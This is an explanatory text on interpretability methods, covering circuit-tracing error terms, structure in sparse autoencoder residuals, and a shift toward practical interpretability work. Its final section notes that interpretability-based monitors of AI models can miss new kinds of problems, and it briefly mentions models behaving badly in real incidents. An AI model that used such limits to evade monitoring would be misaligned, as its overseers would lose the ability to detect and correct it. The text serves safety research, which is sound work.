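Researchers can include the residual as a separate term instead of bounding it. Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, builds a replacement model that uses interpretable features in place of the MLP layers. For a given prompt, the method keeps the original attention patterns and adds an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a layer's output, so the replacement matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

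Any surrogate g matches the model f once the error f − g is added to it, so that match is not evidence for the explanation. It is useful to measure how much of the output depends on the error terms, because if most of it does, the features explain little.

Error terms are also specific to the input for which they were computed. At x = 0.9, the line x − 1/6 gives 0.733 and the model x² gives 0.81, so the error term is 0.077. If x changes to 0.5 and the error term stays fixed, the prediction is 0.41, but the model gives 0.25. The line alone gives 0.33, so adding the error term makes this prediction worse. Predictions about interventions therefore need to be tested on the original model.

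### Structure in what sparse autoencoders miss

A fixed correction would matter less if the residual were small random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it is for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's internal values from a few entries in a learned dictionary. For a list of values x, the residual is x − Sae(x), where Sae(x) is the reconstruction. The study covered autoencoders for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers fitted their formulas to 150,000 sets of internal values and tested them on about 97,000 others.

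Depending on the autoencoder, a linear formula in x explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. An ordinary least-squares surrogate that uses all the features leaves a residual that a linear formula can't predict. A sparse autoencoder can use only a few dictionary entries at a time, so its residual can still have some linear structure.

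Larger autoencoders also do poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so average reconstruction quality can be high even when reconstruction of certain kinds of text is consistently poor.

Engels and colleagues then split the residual into a part that a linear formula predicts and a part that it doesn't. In the middle layers they examined, the unpredicted part stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries was fixed. If this trend holds for much larger dictionaries, which it may not, enlarging the dictionary will not remove the unpredicted part, and that part is a class error due to the form of the surrogate.

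Two further experiments suggest that the parts differ in kind. When a new autoencoder was trained on each part, the nonlinear part was reconstructed less well, and the entries learned from it were harder to interpret. Both parts affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Predicting the residual from autoencoder outputs at earlier layers reduced the nonlinear part more than improving the choice of dictionary entries did.

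The predictable part of an autoencoder's error is hard to explain, even though it is easy to recover. If the autoencoder misses 20% of the variance and a linear formula predicts half of that, adding the formula would reduce the missing variance to about 10%. But the formula is a table of millions of numbers, so it would improve fidelity without giving people anything they could interpret.

Whether autoencoder errors seem unusually harmful depends on what they are compared with. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up studies found that the difference disappears when the random changes are in directions along which the model's actual internal values vary. So structure in the errors doesn't necessarily make them unusually damaging.

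### Complete accounts and partial tools

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is the need to investigate why models have behaved badly in actual incidents. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

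These decisions are about priorities and don't show that complete accounts are impossible. But they fit the evidence from compact proofs, where useful bounds on whole networks exist only for very small networks.

According to Lindsey, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have proved more tractable, and Anthropic already bases monitors on them. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A partial tool can still be useful when it finds something, because investigators can check the finding against the model's behaviour. When it finds nothing, the conclusion depends on how often the tool misses problems, and a miss rate measured on known cases may not apply to a new kind of problem.
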